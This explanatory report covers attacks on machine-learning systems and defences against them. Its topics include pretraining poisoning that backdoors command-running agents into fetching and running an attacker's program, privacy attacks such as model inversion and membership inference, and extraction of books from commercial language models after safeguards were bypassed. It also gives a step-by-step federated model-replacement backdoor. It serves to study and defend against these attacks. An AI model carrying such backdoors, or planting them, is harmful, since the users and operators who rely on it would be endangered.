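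Graf and colleagues also trained models of up to 1.3 billion parameters on data that included text favouring one company over a competitor. With 0.1 per cent of the tokens poisoned, the largest model chose the favoured company 19 percentage points more often than a clean model did. Fine-tuning on clean data reduced the difference to 2.6 points. Larger models generally kept less of the effect than smaller ones.

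Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, found the opposite trend with a backdoor. They trained agents that run commands on a computer, and poisoned 0.1 per cent of the pretraining tokens so that a trigger would make the agents download and run an attacker's program. The models then went through three stages of clean training. The agent with 4 billion parameters still produced the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts for 92.7 per cent of test requests containing the trigger, compared with 51.9 per cent for the agent with 1.7 billion parameters and 13.1 per cent for the one with 0.6 billion.

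Fine-tuning on clean data could weaken a general preference for one company, because it trains the model on ordinary answers. But if the clean data never pairs the trigger with a harmless response, nothing in it corrects the backdoor.

Hu and colleagues' best result also used about 500,000 poisoned documents, or 0.1 per cent of the tokens, judging by their lowest dose of 0.0005 per cent, which was 2,500 documents. The trigger in that result was ordinary text: file paths that contained a company's name. A rare string of symbols worked on 10.5 per cent of requests at the same dose, and on 1.4 per cent with 2,500 documents, in a single training run. So 2,500 documents, ten times the number that reliably produced gibberish, had very little effect when the behaviour was more complicated and clean training followed. Hu and colleagues gave every model the same amount of training data, so their results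 do not refute Souly and colleagues' claim about a constant number of poisoned documents.

### What an accuracy score leaves out

A model's accuracy on a test set is an average over inputs with and without the trigger:

$$\text{accuracy} = (1-q)\,a_{\text{ordinary}} + q\,a_{\text{triggered}}$$

Here $q$ is the share of test inputs that contain the trigger, and the two values of $a$ are the model's accuracy on inputs with and without it. In a normal test set $q$ is zero, so the second term disappears and a model that fails on every marked scan can score as well as a clean one. Even if 10 of 10,000 test scans happened to have the mark, failing on all ten would lower the score by at most 0.1 percentage points.

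The experiments match the formula. Hu and colleagues' poisoned models with 4 billion parameters averaged 58.5 per cent on general benchmarks, compared with 58.3 per cent for the clean model. Souly and colleagues' backdoored models also behaved normally when the input contained a phrase similar to the trigger, so a tester who guesses almost the right phrase may see nothing wrong.

Benchmarks can also miss harm that has no trigger. According to *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, a review article, Alber and colleagues' models scored the same as before on standard benchmarks, which included multiple-choice questions from medical exams. To find the harm, Alber and colleagues had to read hundreds of passages that the models wrote about the poisoned topics.

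Accuracy tests are more useful against an attack on chosen inputs if the hospital breaks down the results by type of finding, age group and source clinic. If poisoning made the model miss half of the 400 small bleeds among 10,000 test scans, overall accuracy would fall by only two percentage points.

The labels in the test set need independent checking. If the hospital sets aside a tenth of a poisoned archive for testing, the test set contains false labels too, and repeating them raises the model's score. Radiologists should relabel a random sample without seeing the original labels.

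If the model makes no errors on 3,000 random scans, the hospital can be 95 per cent confident that the model's error rate on such scans is below about 0.1 per cent. This limit does not apply to scans that an attacker has marked.

### Limiting who can supply data

The simplest defence is to use fewer and better-known sources, which assumes that most poisoned data comes from strangers. In their supplement, Alber and colleagues sort the parts of the Pile by how easily someone could plant medical falsehoods in them. They classify open web crawls and video subtitles as vulnerable, and summaries of medical research and court opinions as stable. They also classify Wikipedia as stable, although its snapshots can preserve false edits made just before they are taken.

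The hospital can also cap the number of scans it accepts from each outside clinic. If an attack needed 250 false labels and no clinic could supply more than 50 scans, the attacker would have to control at least five clinics. A cap works only if identities are hard to fake. The spammer who opens several hundred email accounts would get around a cap on each account.

Strict limits make the data less varied. A model for a rare disease, or for a language with little text online, may depend on sources that a strict rule would exclude. Graf and colleagues add that poisoned text can more easily make up a large share of the text in a small language, so some of the developers who most need to keep their sources are also the most exposed to poisoning.

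Graf and colleagues suggest milder measures for web text. A developer can filter comments separately from the rest of a page, give less weight to pages where anyone can post without logging in, and compare copies of a page from different dates. But limiting what strangers can contribute does not protect against bad data from a trusted supplier who is dishonest or mistaken.

### Filtering out unusual examples

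Outlier filtering removes examples that look very different from the rest, on the assumption that poisoned examples will be among them. In the bleed-width example, a filter that rejects records above 20 millimetres would stop the false record of 60. A single false record could then be at most 20, which would raise the estimate only to 11. But nine false records of 20 would all pass the filter and raise the estimate to (90 + 180) / 18 = 15.

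General quality filters are not designed to detect poison, and in Graf and colleagues' simulation they barely distinguished poisoned pages from clean ones. They passed 5.5 per cent of the pages with planted comments and 7.2 per cent of the pages with their natural comments. Some developers also have a model rewrite web text before training. Rewriting removed planted gibberish but kept about two-thirds of the false claims.

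Because a small number of documents may be enough to poison a model, a filter has to catch nearly all of them. If it catches 99 per cent, an attacker who needs 250 documents in the training data has to supply 25,000. That makes the attack harder, but Hu and colleagues warn that poisoned documents written as ordinary prose have few features a filter can recognise.

Filtering also removes good data. If a filter wrongly rejects 1 per cent of the hospital's genuine scans, the hospital loses about 100, and many of them will be unusual, such as scans of children or of rare conditions. The model then becomes less safe for those patients. A radiologist should look at the rejected scans before the hospital discards them.

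### Searching the model for a trigger

After training, a developer can look for a backdoor in the model itself. Neural Cleanse, a method that Wang and colleagues published in 2019, calculates for each possible output the smallest change that makes the model give that output for almost any image. In a model that recognises 40 types of road sign, most types might require a change to hundreds of pixels. If one type requires a change to only ten, those pixels may be a trigger.

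The search relies on the trigger being small, fixed and effective on any image, so it can miss one that covers the whole image faintly or works only on certain kinds of scan. It needs the model's parameters, a set of clean images and a separate calculation for every possible output. It is poorly suited to the hospital's model because two outputs, urgent and not urgent, give too few results to show which one is abnormal.

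Language models are harder to search because the tester knows neither the trigger nor the behaviour to look for. There are about $10^{17}$ possible strings of ten characters from an alphabet of 50, too many to try one by one. Calculations with the model's parameters can guide the search, but finding nothing doesn't prove that the model is clean. Hu and colleagues' most effective trigger was a family of ordinary file paths, which a tester might not recognise as suspicious.

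### Retraining on trusted data

A developer can continue training a suspect model on trusted data to try to make it unlearn the backdoor. Souly and colleagues did this for at least 1,700 further steps with the model that switched to German. The backdoor gradually weakened, but how quickly depended on how they had arranged the poisoned data during training, and they had too few cases to identify a rule. In Hu and colleagues' largest model, the backdoor's success rate was 92.0 per cent after the first stage of clean training and 92.7 per cent after the third.

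Retraining from random parameters on trusted data only is much more reliable because it keeps the poisoned data out of training. This requires enough trusted data to train a good model, and if those data contain poison, the new model will learn it too. The hospital could probably afford to retrain a small model, but the developer of a large language model would have to repeat a very expensive training run.

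Retraining can also help find the source of an attack. The hospital could train one model with a suspicious clinic's scans and another without them, then compare the two on the relabelled sample. If only the first model misses small bleeds, the clinic's labels need checking. This requires an extra training run for each clinic, and it won't reveal a backdoor unless the sample contains the trigger.

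### Certified bounds

Some defences come with a proof that a certain amount of poisoned data cannot change a result. In deep partition aggregation, which Levine and Feizi proposed in 2020, a developer divides the training data into separate parts, trains one model on each part and lets the models vote. The hospital could divide its scans into 50 parts of about 200, using a hash of each image to assign it to a part. A false label would then affect only one part, and so change at most one vote.

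Suppose 40 of the models rank a new scan as urgent and 10 as not urgent. An attacker would have to change 15 votes to produce a tie, so 14 false labels cannot change the result. In general, the number of false labels that the vote is certain to withstand is

$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{v_1 - v_2 - 1}{2} \right\rfloor$$

where $v_1$ and $v_2$ are the votes for the winner and the runner-up, and the brackets mean rounding down. The attacker's skill makes no difference, and neither does the type of poison. Replacing one image with another can affect two parts, so each replacement counts twice.

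The main drawback is lower accuracy, since each model learns from about 200 scans instead of 10,000. The guarantee also varies from scan to scan. A vote of 26 to 24 gives a bound of zero, so the scans the models disagree on most have no protection. The guarantee means only that the poison did not change the result, which may still be wrong.

The method would be very hard to use against as many poisoned documents as the language model experiments used. To withstand 250, the winning answer would need to lead by at least 501 votes, so the developer would have to train and run more than 500 language models.

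### Limiting the harm when poison gets through

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warns that many defences from research may be imperfect or untested in practice. Its *Principles for the security of machine learning* (2022) advises organisations to work out in advance what would happen if a model's error rate suddenly rose and how they would notice, since they can't rely on the model to flag the problem. It also recommends controls outside the model, such as fixed rules that restrict what the model's output can do.

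Whatever the trigger is, a poisoned agent still has to run a command to do damage, so an operator can limit its permissions, run it in an isolated environment and require a person to approve risky commands. Hu and colleagues consider such controls more practical for agents than trying to guarantee clean data. Approval takes time, though, and it fails if the person approves everything out of habit.

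Alber and colleagues tested a similar control for medical text. Their program extracts each medical claim from a model's answer and compares it with a database of 416,302 known relationships, such as which drug treats which disease. It caught 91.9 per cent of harmful passages. The program can catch false claims whether they come from poisoned data or ordinary mistakes, but only in fields where someone has compiled a reliable database.

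Under a simpler rule, a radiologist would read every scan within four hours, however low the model ranks it. A patient with a brain bleed might still wait too long, but the rule limits the delay whether the cause is a backdoor, a false label or a software fault. A shorter limit leaves less room for the model to reorder the list, which reduces the benefit of using it.

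## Measuring what a model reveals about its training data

A trained model can reveal information about the people in its training data, even if nobody has tampered with the data or broken into the archive. The hospitals therefore need to measure how much an outsider or one of their partners could learn from the model.

### Attacks with overlapping names

Official texts often group several attacks under one heading, partly because their names overlap. "Extraction" can mean copying passages of the training data or copying the model itself. The survey *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) calls the latter "model extraction". NIST classifies model theft as a privacy attack, along with attacks that expose information about patients.

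| Attack | What the attacker gets | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Model inversion | Features of the training data, such as a typical image of one category or a missing fact about one person | A picture that resembles an employee whom a door camera recognises |
| Membership inference | Whether a particular record was in the training data | Confirmation that a patient's scan was in a stroke archive |
| Verbatim extraction | An exact or nearly exact copy of part of the training data | A note about a patient, repeated by a chatbot that trained on it |
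| Model theft | The model, or a copy that behaves in much the same way | A rival's model, trained on the answers of the hospitals' model |

If all the training records come from patients with a rare disease, anyone who learns through membership inference that a person's record is among them also learns that person's diagnosis. Model theft mainly hurts the model's owner, but it can also lead to the other attacks, because someone with a copy can study its parameters for as long as they like.

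How much an attack reveals depends heavily on what the attacker can see. *Breaking the Black-Box* (2024) distinguishes among white-box attacks, which use the model's parameters; black-box attacks, which use only its confidence scores; and label-only attacks, which use only its final answers.

### Inferring a gene from a dose

Fredrikson, Lantz and colleagues named model inversion in *Privacy in Pharmacogenetics* (2014). They studied a model that recommends doses of warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. The right dose depends on factors including a patient's age, height, weight and genes, and the model had learned this relationship from data on 2,644 patients.

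The attacker has the model and wants to know which variant of a gene a patient has. He already knows her age, build and actual dose, along with published figures on how common each variant is and how large the model's errors tend to be. The attack has four steps:

1. List the possible variants of the gene.
2. Run the model on the patient's known details with each variant in turn.
3. Give each variant a weight, which is higher if the variant is common and if the predicted dose is close to her real one.
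4. Choose the variant with the highest weight.

In symbols, the weight of variant $g$ is

$$\text{weight}(g) = p(g)\;\pi\big(y, f(x, g)\big)$$

Here $p(g)$ is the share of people with the variant, $x$ is what the attacker knows about the patient, $f(x,g)$ is the model's prediction and $y$ is her real dose. The function $\pi$ measures how likely a real dose of $y$ is when the model predicts $f(x,g)$. If other details are also unknown, the attacker tries every combination and adds up the weights.

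Suppose the patient takes 24 milligrams a week and the model's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 8 milligrams. With invented figures for the three variants, the calculation looks like this:

| Variant | Share of people | Predicted dose | Fit with 24 mg | Weight | Chance that she has it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G/G | 36% | 42 mg | 0.08 | 0.03 | 5% |
| A/G | 34% | 32 mg | 0.61 | 0.21 | 39% |
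| A/A | 30% | 22 mg | 0.97 | 0.29 | 55% |

Without the model, the attacker would have guessed G/G. In the real experiment, guessing the most common variant of one gene was right for 36 per cent of patients, and the attack was right up to 22 percentage points more often. For a second gene, the attack was no more accurate than guessing.

Other researchers call this attack attribute inference, because it fills in one missing fact. *Robust Privacy* (2026), for example, uses "model inversion" only for attacks that reconstruct typical examples of the training data.

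### The objection that this is only statistics

The warfarin attack exploits a medical fact that holds for everyone. Francis (2025), in *Towards Better Attribute Inference Vulnerability Measures*, illustrates the problem with a dataset of professions. An "attack" that guesses the sex of construction workers might be right 98 per cent of the time, but if 98 per cent of construction workers are men, it has revealed nothing about anyone in the dataset. A keynote talk, *Differential Privacy and Data Analysis*, gives the example of an insurer that knows Alice smokes, reads a study linking smoking to lung cancer and raises her premium. The study would have hurt her just as much if she had not taken part.

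To separate a leak from a general fact, an auditor can run the same attack on a model trained without that person:

$$\text{leak} = \Pr[\text{correct} \mid \text{trained with her}] - \Pr[\text{correct} \mid \text{trained without her}]$$

Training a new model for every patient takes a lot of computation. Evaluators can use less by running the attack on one model and comparing its success on people in the training data with its success on similar people outside it. Francis believes that Yeom, Fredrikson and Jha were the first to use such a baseline for this kind of attack.

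On this test, the warfarin model did leak something about the patients in its training data, but far less than the 22 points suggest. The attack was only 3 percentage points more accurate for those patients than for others. Francis concludes that Fredrikson and colleagues misjudged the risk, which seems a little harsh, since they reported the gap themselves and found that it persisted, on average, over 100 different splits of the patients.

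*Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?* (Jayaraman and Evans, 2022) compares attribute inference attacks with imputation, the statistical practice of filling in missing values. Earlier attacks did no better than imputation by someone who had good data on similar people but no access to the model. A new white-box attack did better than imputation when the attacker had little data. Jayaraman and Evans tried to identify Hispanic patients in Texas hospital records and checked the 100 records about which each method was most confident. An attacker with 5,000 records of their own was right about 62 per cent of them without the model and 64 per cent with it. With only 50 records, the figures were 24 and 50 per cent.

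The model in that experiment mostly revealed patterns in the population, so patients outside the training data were exposed too. Jayaraman and Evans cite Graham Cormode's argument that inference from such patterns should still count as a privacy risk if it lets someone guess more accurately about an individual. The argument is reasonable, because a patient whose illness becomes known is harmed by either kind of inference. But leaving her record out of the training data would prevent only the inferences that depend on that record, so an auditor should report the gain from those separately from the attacker's total gain.

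### Reconstructing a face

In 2015, Fredrikson and others attacked face recognition models. As *Adversarial Attacks and Defences* (2018) describes it, an attacker with access to the model and a person's name could recover an image of that person's face. The method is training in reverse. Training keeps the images fixed and adjusts the parameters, while inversion keeps the parameters fixed and adjusts an image:

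$$x \leftarrow x + \eta \, \nabla_x \log P(y \mid x)$$

Here $x$ is the image, $P(y \mid x)$ is the model's confidence that it shows person $y$, and $\eta$ is the step size. An attacker without the parameters must estimate the gradient from many queries. According to *Unstoppable Attack* (2023), this took 50 to 80 days for some of the networks in the 2015 study.

Adjusting pixels one by one often produces a blur that the model accepts but no person would recognise. Newer attacks therefore use a generator, a network trained on public photographs that turns a short list of numbers into a realistic face. The attacker searches for the best list of numbers, $u$. Ho, Koh and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Model Inversion Evaluation*, give the general form, shown here with slightly different letters:

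$$u^{*} = \arg\min_{u} \Big( -\log P\big(y \mid G(u)\big) + \lambda \, R(u) \Big)$$

$G(u)$ is the face the generator makes from $u$. The first term is small when the model assigns a high probability to the face belonging to the target. $R(u)$ penalizes unrealistic faces, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of this penalty.

This kind of inversion is most dangerous when each category represents one person, as with the door camera. The hospitals' model has only two categories, and thousands of patients share the "urgent" one. Inverting it would probably produce a typical urgent scan that identifies nobody, so membership inference is the more useful test for the hospitals.

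### Why published success rates disagree

Researchers usually measure an inversion attack's success by checking whether a second model, trained on the same private faces, identifies the reconstructed picture as the target. Ho and colleagues found that this test often passes pictures that look nothing like the person, because the two models make the same errors. They re-scored 27 attack set-ups by using Gemini 2.0, a general-purpose model, to compare each picture with real photographs. One attack's success rate fell from 91 to 28 per cent, and the rate for another, which used a generator trained on faces in works of art, fell from 72.5 to 1.6 per cent. None of the set-ups reached 80 per cent under the new scoring.

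Gemini also made mistakes in a test on real photographs, where it missed about 6 per cent of matching pairs and wrongly accepted about 4 per cent of non-matching pairs. These error rates are too low to explain the difference.

*Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (Smith, Torp and Breuer, 2026) argues that standard tests can also make models look safer than they are. The researchers gave the attacker full access to the parameters, changed the formula the attack minimises, and made its steps ten times larger. On one face dataset, measured success rose by a factor of 1.16 to 6.59. It rose from 82 to 97 per cent for a model with no defence, and from 10.5 to 69 per cent for a model with NegLS, a defence that weakens the gradients the attack follows.

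Smith and colleagues still used a conventional evaluator for these figures, so some of the 97 per cent may be the false successes that Ho and colleagues describe. When they scored the same pictures with an evaluator trained to resist altered images, one model's result rose from 43 to 90 per cent. The two studies are compatible, since an audit can miss leaks if the attack is weak and miscount them if the evaluator is poor. An auditor should adapt the attack to the defence and have people compare a sample of the pictures with real photographs.

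### Copying text word for word

Verbatim extraction is easier to judge, because the auditor can compare the output with the original. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tried to recover books from four commercial models in August and September 2025, using only the access that a paying customer gets. They measured the share of a book that appeared in long, nearly exact passages.

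Researchers extracted up to 95.8 per cent of the first Harry Potter book from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8 per cent from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3 per cent from Grok 3 and 4.0 per cent from GPT-4.1. They had to bypass safeguards to extract text from Claude and GPT-4.1, but not from Gemini or Grok. The settings differed between models, so the figures cannot be used to rank them.

Most of the other experiments recovered 10 per cent of a book or less, although the researchers had mainly picked books that an earlier study had found to be heavily memorised. That study, *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025), found that larger models generally memorise more, but models of similar size from different developers can memorise very different amounts of the same book.

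The results show that safeguards on a commercial product may fail to stop extraction. They don't show that a medical chatbot would repeat patients' notes, because a famous book probably appears in the training data many times, in whole or in quotations, whereas a patient's note may appear only once. The hospitals' own model can't repeat a scan in an answer because it outputs only a number between 0 and 1.

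### Testing for membership

A simple membership test works because training lowers a model's loss on its training data. If the model's loss on a patient's scan is lower than its average loss on training scans, the attacker guesses that the scan was in the training data. The guess is often wrong for easy scans, which have a low loss whether or not the model trained on them.

A stronger test, called LiRA, allows for how easy each scan is. The attacker trains several models of his own, some with the scan and some without it, and checks which group the real model resembles:

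$$\Lambda = \frac{p(s \mid \text{trained with the scan})}{p(s \mid \text{trained without it})}$$

Here $s$ is the real model's score for the scan, and a large $\Lambda$ suggests membership. Suppose an unusual scan gets about 0.95 from models that trained on it and about 0.60 from the others. A score of 0.94 from the real model is then strong evidence that it trained on the scan. If both groups give about 0.95, the score is not evidence either way.

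Training these extra models takes a lot of compute, so researchers had mostly used strong tests on small models and weaker tests on large ones. *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) extended LiRA to language models with up to a billion parameters, which is still small by commercial standards.

Language models fine-tuned on a smaller dataset can reveal some of its members, meaning the examples used in fine-tuning. *Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models* (2026) reports an attack that identified 19.8 per cent of members in one dataset while wrongly flagging 1 per cent of non-members. In another dataset, it identified 2.6 per cent of members while wrongly flagging 0.1 per cent of non-members. Attacks that did not use a second model for comparison did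 little better than chance.

### Running an audit

One of the large hospitals could audit a model trained on its own 10,000 scans as follows:

1. Choose the threat model. Write down who the attacker is, what he can see and what he already knows. A radiologist's account may show only scores. In the joint project, every hospital receives the parameters in each round, so the audit should assume white-box access. (The server also receives updates, which can themselves reveal scans.)
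2. Divide the patients at random into two halves and train a copy of the model on one half. Keep all of a patient's scans in the same half.
3. Set the baseline. Run each attack on both halves, and also measure how well someone could guess without the model.
4. Use several attacks, including one adapted to whatever defence the model has.
5. Report the share of members that each attack identifies when it wrongly accuses 1 per cent and 0.1 per cent of non-members, with the number of people tested. Report rare conditions and small age groups separately.

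Average accuracy is a poor measure of risk. Suppose there is one scan per patient, with 5,000 members and 5,000 non-members. Attack A flags 60 per cent of members and 40 per cent of non-members as members, so it is right 60 per cent of the time, both overall and when it flags someone. Attack B flags 2 per cent of members and 0.1 per cent of non-members, which is 100 members and 5 non-members. Its overall accuracy is about 51 per cent, but 95 per cent of the people it flags are members.

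The 95 per cent figure assumes equal numbers of members and non-members. If only one in a hundred of the people an attacker checks was in the training data, attack B would be right about 17 per cent of the time when it identified someone as a member. *Automatic Calibration for Membership Inference Attack on Large Language Models* (Zare Zade, Qiang and colleagues, 2025) notes that membership tests commonly misidentify non-members as members. Measuring a false positive rate of 0.1 per cent also requires a large sample, because 500 non-members would produce an average of only 0.5 false positives.

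An auditor can also plant canaries, which are easily recognised artificial records, and test whether the model reveals them. NIST says canaries may give a better estimate of leakage than ordinary records. Canaries should go only into the audit copy, because artificial scans with invented labels could poison the working model.

A failed attack doesn't prove that the model is private, since a better attack may exist. The hospital needs a mathematical guarantee if it wants a limit that holds against every attack.

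### What differential privacy guarantees

Differential privacy limits how much one person's data can change what a training process releases. The process must include some randomness, so that the same data can lead to different models. It satisfies $\varepsilon$-differential privacy if, for any two datasets $D_1$ and $D_2$ that differ in one record, and any set of possible results $S$,

$$\Pr[K(D_1) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon} \, \Pr[K(D_2) \in S]$$

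Here $K$ is the training process and $e$ is about 2.718. A small $\varepsilon$ means the result would have been almost as likely without the person's record.

The definition leads directly to a limit on membership inference. By Bayes' rule, an attacker who sees the model multiplies his earlier odds that the record was included by the ratio of the two probabilities, which can't exceed $e^{\varepsilon}$. If he began with even odds, his certainty $p$ satisfies

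$$\frac{p}{1-p} \le e^{\varepsilon} \qquad \text{so} \qquad p \le \frac{e^{\varepsilon}}{1+e^{\varepsilon}}$$

For $\varepsilon = 1$, this is 2.718 / 3.718, or about 73 per cent. For $\varepsilon = 8$, it is 2,981 / 2,982, or more than 99.9 per cent.

| $\varepsilon$ | Highest certainty, starting from even odds | Highest certainty, starting from 1 chance in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 0.11% |
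| 1 | 73.1% | 0.27% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 12.9% |
| 8 | 99.97% | 74.9% |

These are upper limits on what any attacker can achieve, and real attackers may achieve much less. But at $\varepsilon = 8$ the guarantee rules out very little, so a supplier who advertises "differential privacy" without giving $\varepsilon$ has promised almost nothing. The US Census Bureau used $\varepsilon = 19.61$ for its 2020 release.

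The buyer should also ask what counts as one record. If the guarantee covers single scans and a patient has eight, an $\varepsilon$ of 1 per scan becomes 8 for the patient. Many training methods use a weaker definition, which adds a second number, $\delta$, to allow a small probability of a larger leak.

An audit can show that a claimed $\varepsilon$ is wrong. Under the definition above, the share of members an attack correctly identifies can be at most $e^{\varepsilon}$ times the share of non-members it wrongly identifies as members. Attack B's ratio was 2 to 0.1, or 20, which requires an $\varepsilon$ of at least about 3. If a supplier had claimed an $\varepsilon$ of 1, which allows a ratio of at most 2.7, either the claim or the software would be wrong, unless chance explains the result.

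Differential privacy doesn't prevent model theft. It also doesn't prevent inferences about a whole population, which an insurer could still use to raise a person's premium. Jayaraman and Evans found that differential privacy did not stop their white-box attack, because the attack also relied on inferences about the population.

### The cost in accuracy

The most widely used method, DP-SGD, limits how far any single record can move the parameters in a training step and then adds random noise. The noise makes the model less accurate, especially when there is little data. Accuracy is likely to fall most for rare conditions, because a pattern found in only a few scans is hard to distinguish from the influence of one patient.

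To estimate how differential privacy could harm patients, Fredrikson and colleagues built differentially private versions of the warfarin model with methods available in 2014 and simulated 90 days of treatment for 853 patients. With $\varepsilon$ at 1 or below, the attack worked no better on patients in the training data than on others. But with $\varepsilon$ at 5 or below, the risk of death and other serious outcomes was up to 1.26 times as high as under the standard practice of giving everyone the same starting dose. They found no value of $\varepsilon$ that both protected patients' genetic information and kept the doses safe.

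Training methods have improved since then, and the hospitals have 100,000 scans rather than 2,644 patients, so they could lose much less accuracy. To measure the loss, they would have to train models with several values of $\varepsilon$ and compare how many urgent scans each one misses. If no value is acceptable, Fredrikson and colleagues suggest strict control over who can use the model. Limiting queries and rounding scores also slow attacks, but they don't help against a partner who has the parameters.

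### A harm without a malfunction

Responsibility for these attacks is hard to assign to one team. The attacker may have a valid account and send ordinary queries, so a security team looking for intrusions may find nothing. A safety team measuring accuracy may also see no problem, because the model gives correct answers. The warfarin model is useful because it has learned how genes affect the dose, and the attack relies on that same relationship.

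Privacy law mostly regulates personal data, and lawyers have usually treated models as intellectual property instead. Veale, Binns and Edwards argue in *Algorithms that remember* that inversion and membership inference could make some models personal data under EU data protection law. A hospital might then need the same legal grounds to share such a model as to share patient records. A German court has reasoned similarly about copyright. According to Ahmed and colleagues, it ruled in a case against OpenAI that text memorised inside a model can be an infringing copy, though the decision was under appeal when they wrote.

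If a model was not trained on a patient's records, she has a weaker privacy claim when someone uses it to guess her illness. That harm fits better in a safety assessment that covers everyone the system affects.

Smith and colleagues found that models resistant to altered inputs tend to reveal more of their training images. If the hospitals use adversarial training to stop attackers from disguising a scan, they should therefore repeat the privacy audit before they release the new model.

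## How malicious participants attack federated learning

In a federated project, the server cannot use defences that depend on inspecting the data, and each participant calculates its update on its own computers. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2018) points out that this lets a malicious participant influence the shared model directly, whereas ordinary poisoning works only through the training data.

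The server can't simply reject strange updates, because honest updates also differ when hospitals treat different patients. The hospitals joined the project to learn from each other's patients. A children's hospital, for example, may send an honest update that looks unlike the other nineteen.

### Where the word "Byzantine" comes from

Lamport, Shostak and Pease (1982) introduced the term in *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, a paper about computer systems in which a broken component sends conflicting information to different parts. In their story of generals and traitors, a commander sends an order to his lieutenants. All the loyal lieutenants must obey the same order, and if the commander is loyal, it must be the order he sent. (Lamport first wanted the generals to be Albanian, until a colleague pointed out that there were Albanians outside Albania.)

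Three generals who exchange unsigned messages can't reliably agree on a plan if one of them may be a traitor. Suppose the commander orders one lieutenant to attack, and the other lieutenant says he was ordered to retreat. The first lieutenant can't tell whether the commander sent two different orders or the other lieutenant is lying. Pease, Shostak and Lamport showed in *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults* that a system generally needs $3n+1$ computers to withstand $n$ faulty ones, though $2n+1$ are enough if they sign their messages.

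Federated learning keeps the Byzantine generals problem's assumption that a faulty participant may send anything, whatever the reason. The rest of the problem fits less well. The hospitals all receive the same model from one server, so they don't need a procedure for agreeing on one. Honest hospitals' updates also differ from one another, whereas loyal lieutenants all obey the same order. By the $3n+1$ formula, the loyal computers in a group of twenty can agree despite up to six traitors, but that doesn't help a server identify which of twenty different updates are honest.

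Some researchers use the term "Byzantine attack" more narrowly. *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses it for attempts to make a model worse overall and treats backdoors separately. A supplier who claims protection against Byzantine attacks may therefore never have tested for backdoors.

### Poisoned data and manipulated updates

A participant with poisoned data still follows the training procedure and may not know that the data are bad. In update poisoning, which most researchers call model poisoning, the participant manipulates the numbers it sends and doesn't need to do any training.

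Data poisoning restricts the attacker because the training procedure still computes the update. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a function that returns the larger of two numbers. Its gradient with respect to either number is always 0 or 1. False data can change which of these values appears, but only an attacker who writes the update directly can submit a gradient of 50.

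Update poisoning requires more access than data poisoning. A clinic can supply false labels without ever seeing the hospitals' training software, but an attacker has to control that software to send invented updates. *PoiCGAN* (2026), which proposes a new data poisoning attack, describes update poisoning as needing more resources, depending more on system permissions and being easier for the server to detect.

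An attacker who can manipulate model updates needs far fewer participants than one who can only poison training data. In an image experiment by Bagdasaryan and colleagues, manipulating the updates of 1 per cent of participants worked as well as poisoning the data of 20 per cent. In another experiment, with about 80,000 participants, they made a model that suggests the next word give the attacker's word about half the time after a chosen phrase. This took eight participants with manipulated updates. With poisoned data, it took 400 according to the paper's introduction, but 2.5 per cent, or about 2,000, according to its results section.

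### How one hospital can control the average

Suppose the server gives all twenty hospitals equal weight. If one of them wants the average update to be $\Delta^{*}$, it can send

$$\Delta_{\text{attacker}} = 20\,\Delta^{*} - \sum_{\text{others}} \Delta_k$$

The subtraction cancels the other hospitals' updates, and the server's division by 20 leaves $\Delta^{*}$, whatever its size.

In a model trained by twenty hospitals, one parameter starts at 0.500. Four large hospitals send updates of +0.020 each and fifteen honest small ones send +0.010 each, for a total of 0.230. The remaining small hospital wants to lower the parameter to 0.300, a change of −0.200, so it sends 20 × (−0.200) − 0.230 = −4.230. The twenty updates then add up to −4.000, and their average of −0.200 lowers the parameter to 0.300.

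The attacker usually won't know what the other participants are about to send, but this makes little difference. If it simply sends −4.000, the parameter still falls to 0.3115.

When the server weights hospitals by their number of scans, an attacker with a large share of the weight has to multiply its update by less than 20, and one with a small share by more. A hospital with 10 per cent of the weight would multiply by 10, and one with 3.75 per cent by about 27. But the hospitals report their own scan counts. A small hospital that claims to have 96,250 scans, as many as the other nineteen combined, gets half the weight and only has to multiply by 2.

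### Replacing the model to plant a backdoor

An attacker who sends random large numbers will ruin the model, and the radiologists will notice. Bagdasaryan and colleagues showed how to use the same weakness to plant a backdoor while keeping the model accurate. With twenty equally weighted hospitals, their model replacement attack would work like this:

1. The attacker copies the current joint model, $w_t$, and trains the copy on ordinary scans mixed with urgent scans that have a certain mark and the false label "not urgent".
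2. It uses small training steps, so that the resulting model, $X$, stays close to $w_t$ and still ranks ordinary scans well.
3. It calculates the difference $X - w_t$ and multiplies it by 20.
4. It sends the result to the server as its update.

The server then calculates

$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \frac{1}{20}\Big(20\,(X - w_t) + \sum_{\text{others}}\Delta_k\Big) = X + \frac{1}{20}\sum_{\text{others}}\Delta_k$$

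Multiplying by 20 cancels the division by 20, so the joint model becomes the attacker's model plus a small contribution from everyone else. Late in training, the honest updates largely cancel each other out, and almost nothing but $X$ remains. (The factor is 20 only if the server applies the full average. If it applies half, the attacker has to multiply by 40.)

Bagdasaryan and colleagues tested the attack on an image classifier trained by 100 participants, ten of whom the server picked at random in each round. The attacker wanted the model to mistake cars with a certain feature, such as racing stripes, for birds. A single malicious update made the model misclassify almost all the test images with that feature, without reducing its accuracy on other images. The test images for each feature were altered copies of only three photographs, so this result may not hold for a wider range of cars.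 Poisoned data alone failed to plant the backdoor in a single round.

The attacker in this experiment did not have to alter the cars. A hospital could similarly choose a feature that already occurs in some scans, such as a rare type of implant, as the trigger, and the model would rank those patients too low without anyone adding a mark to the scans.

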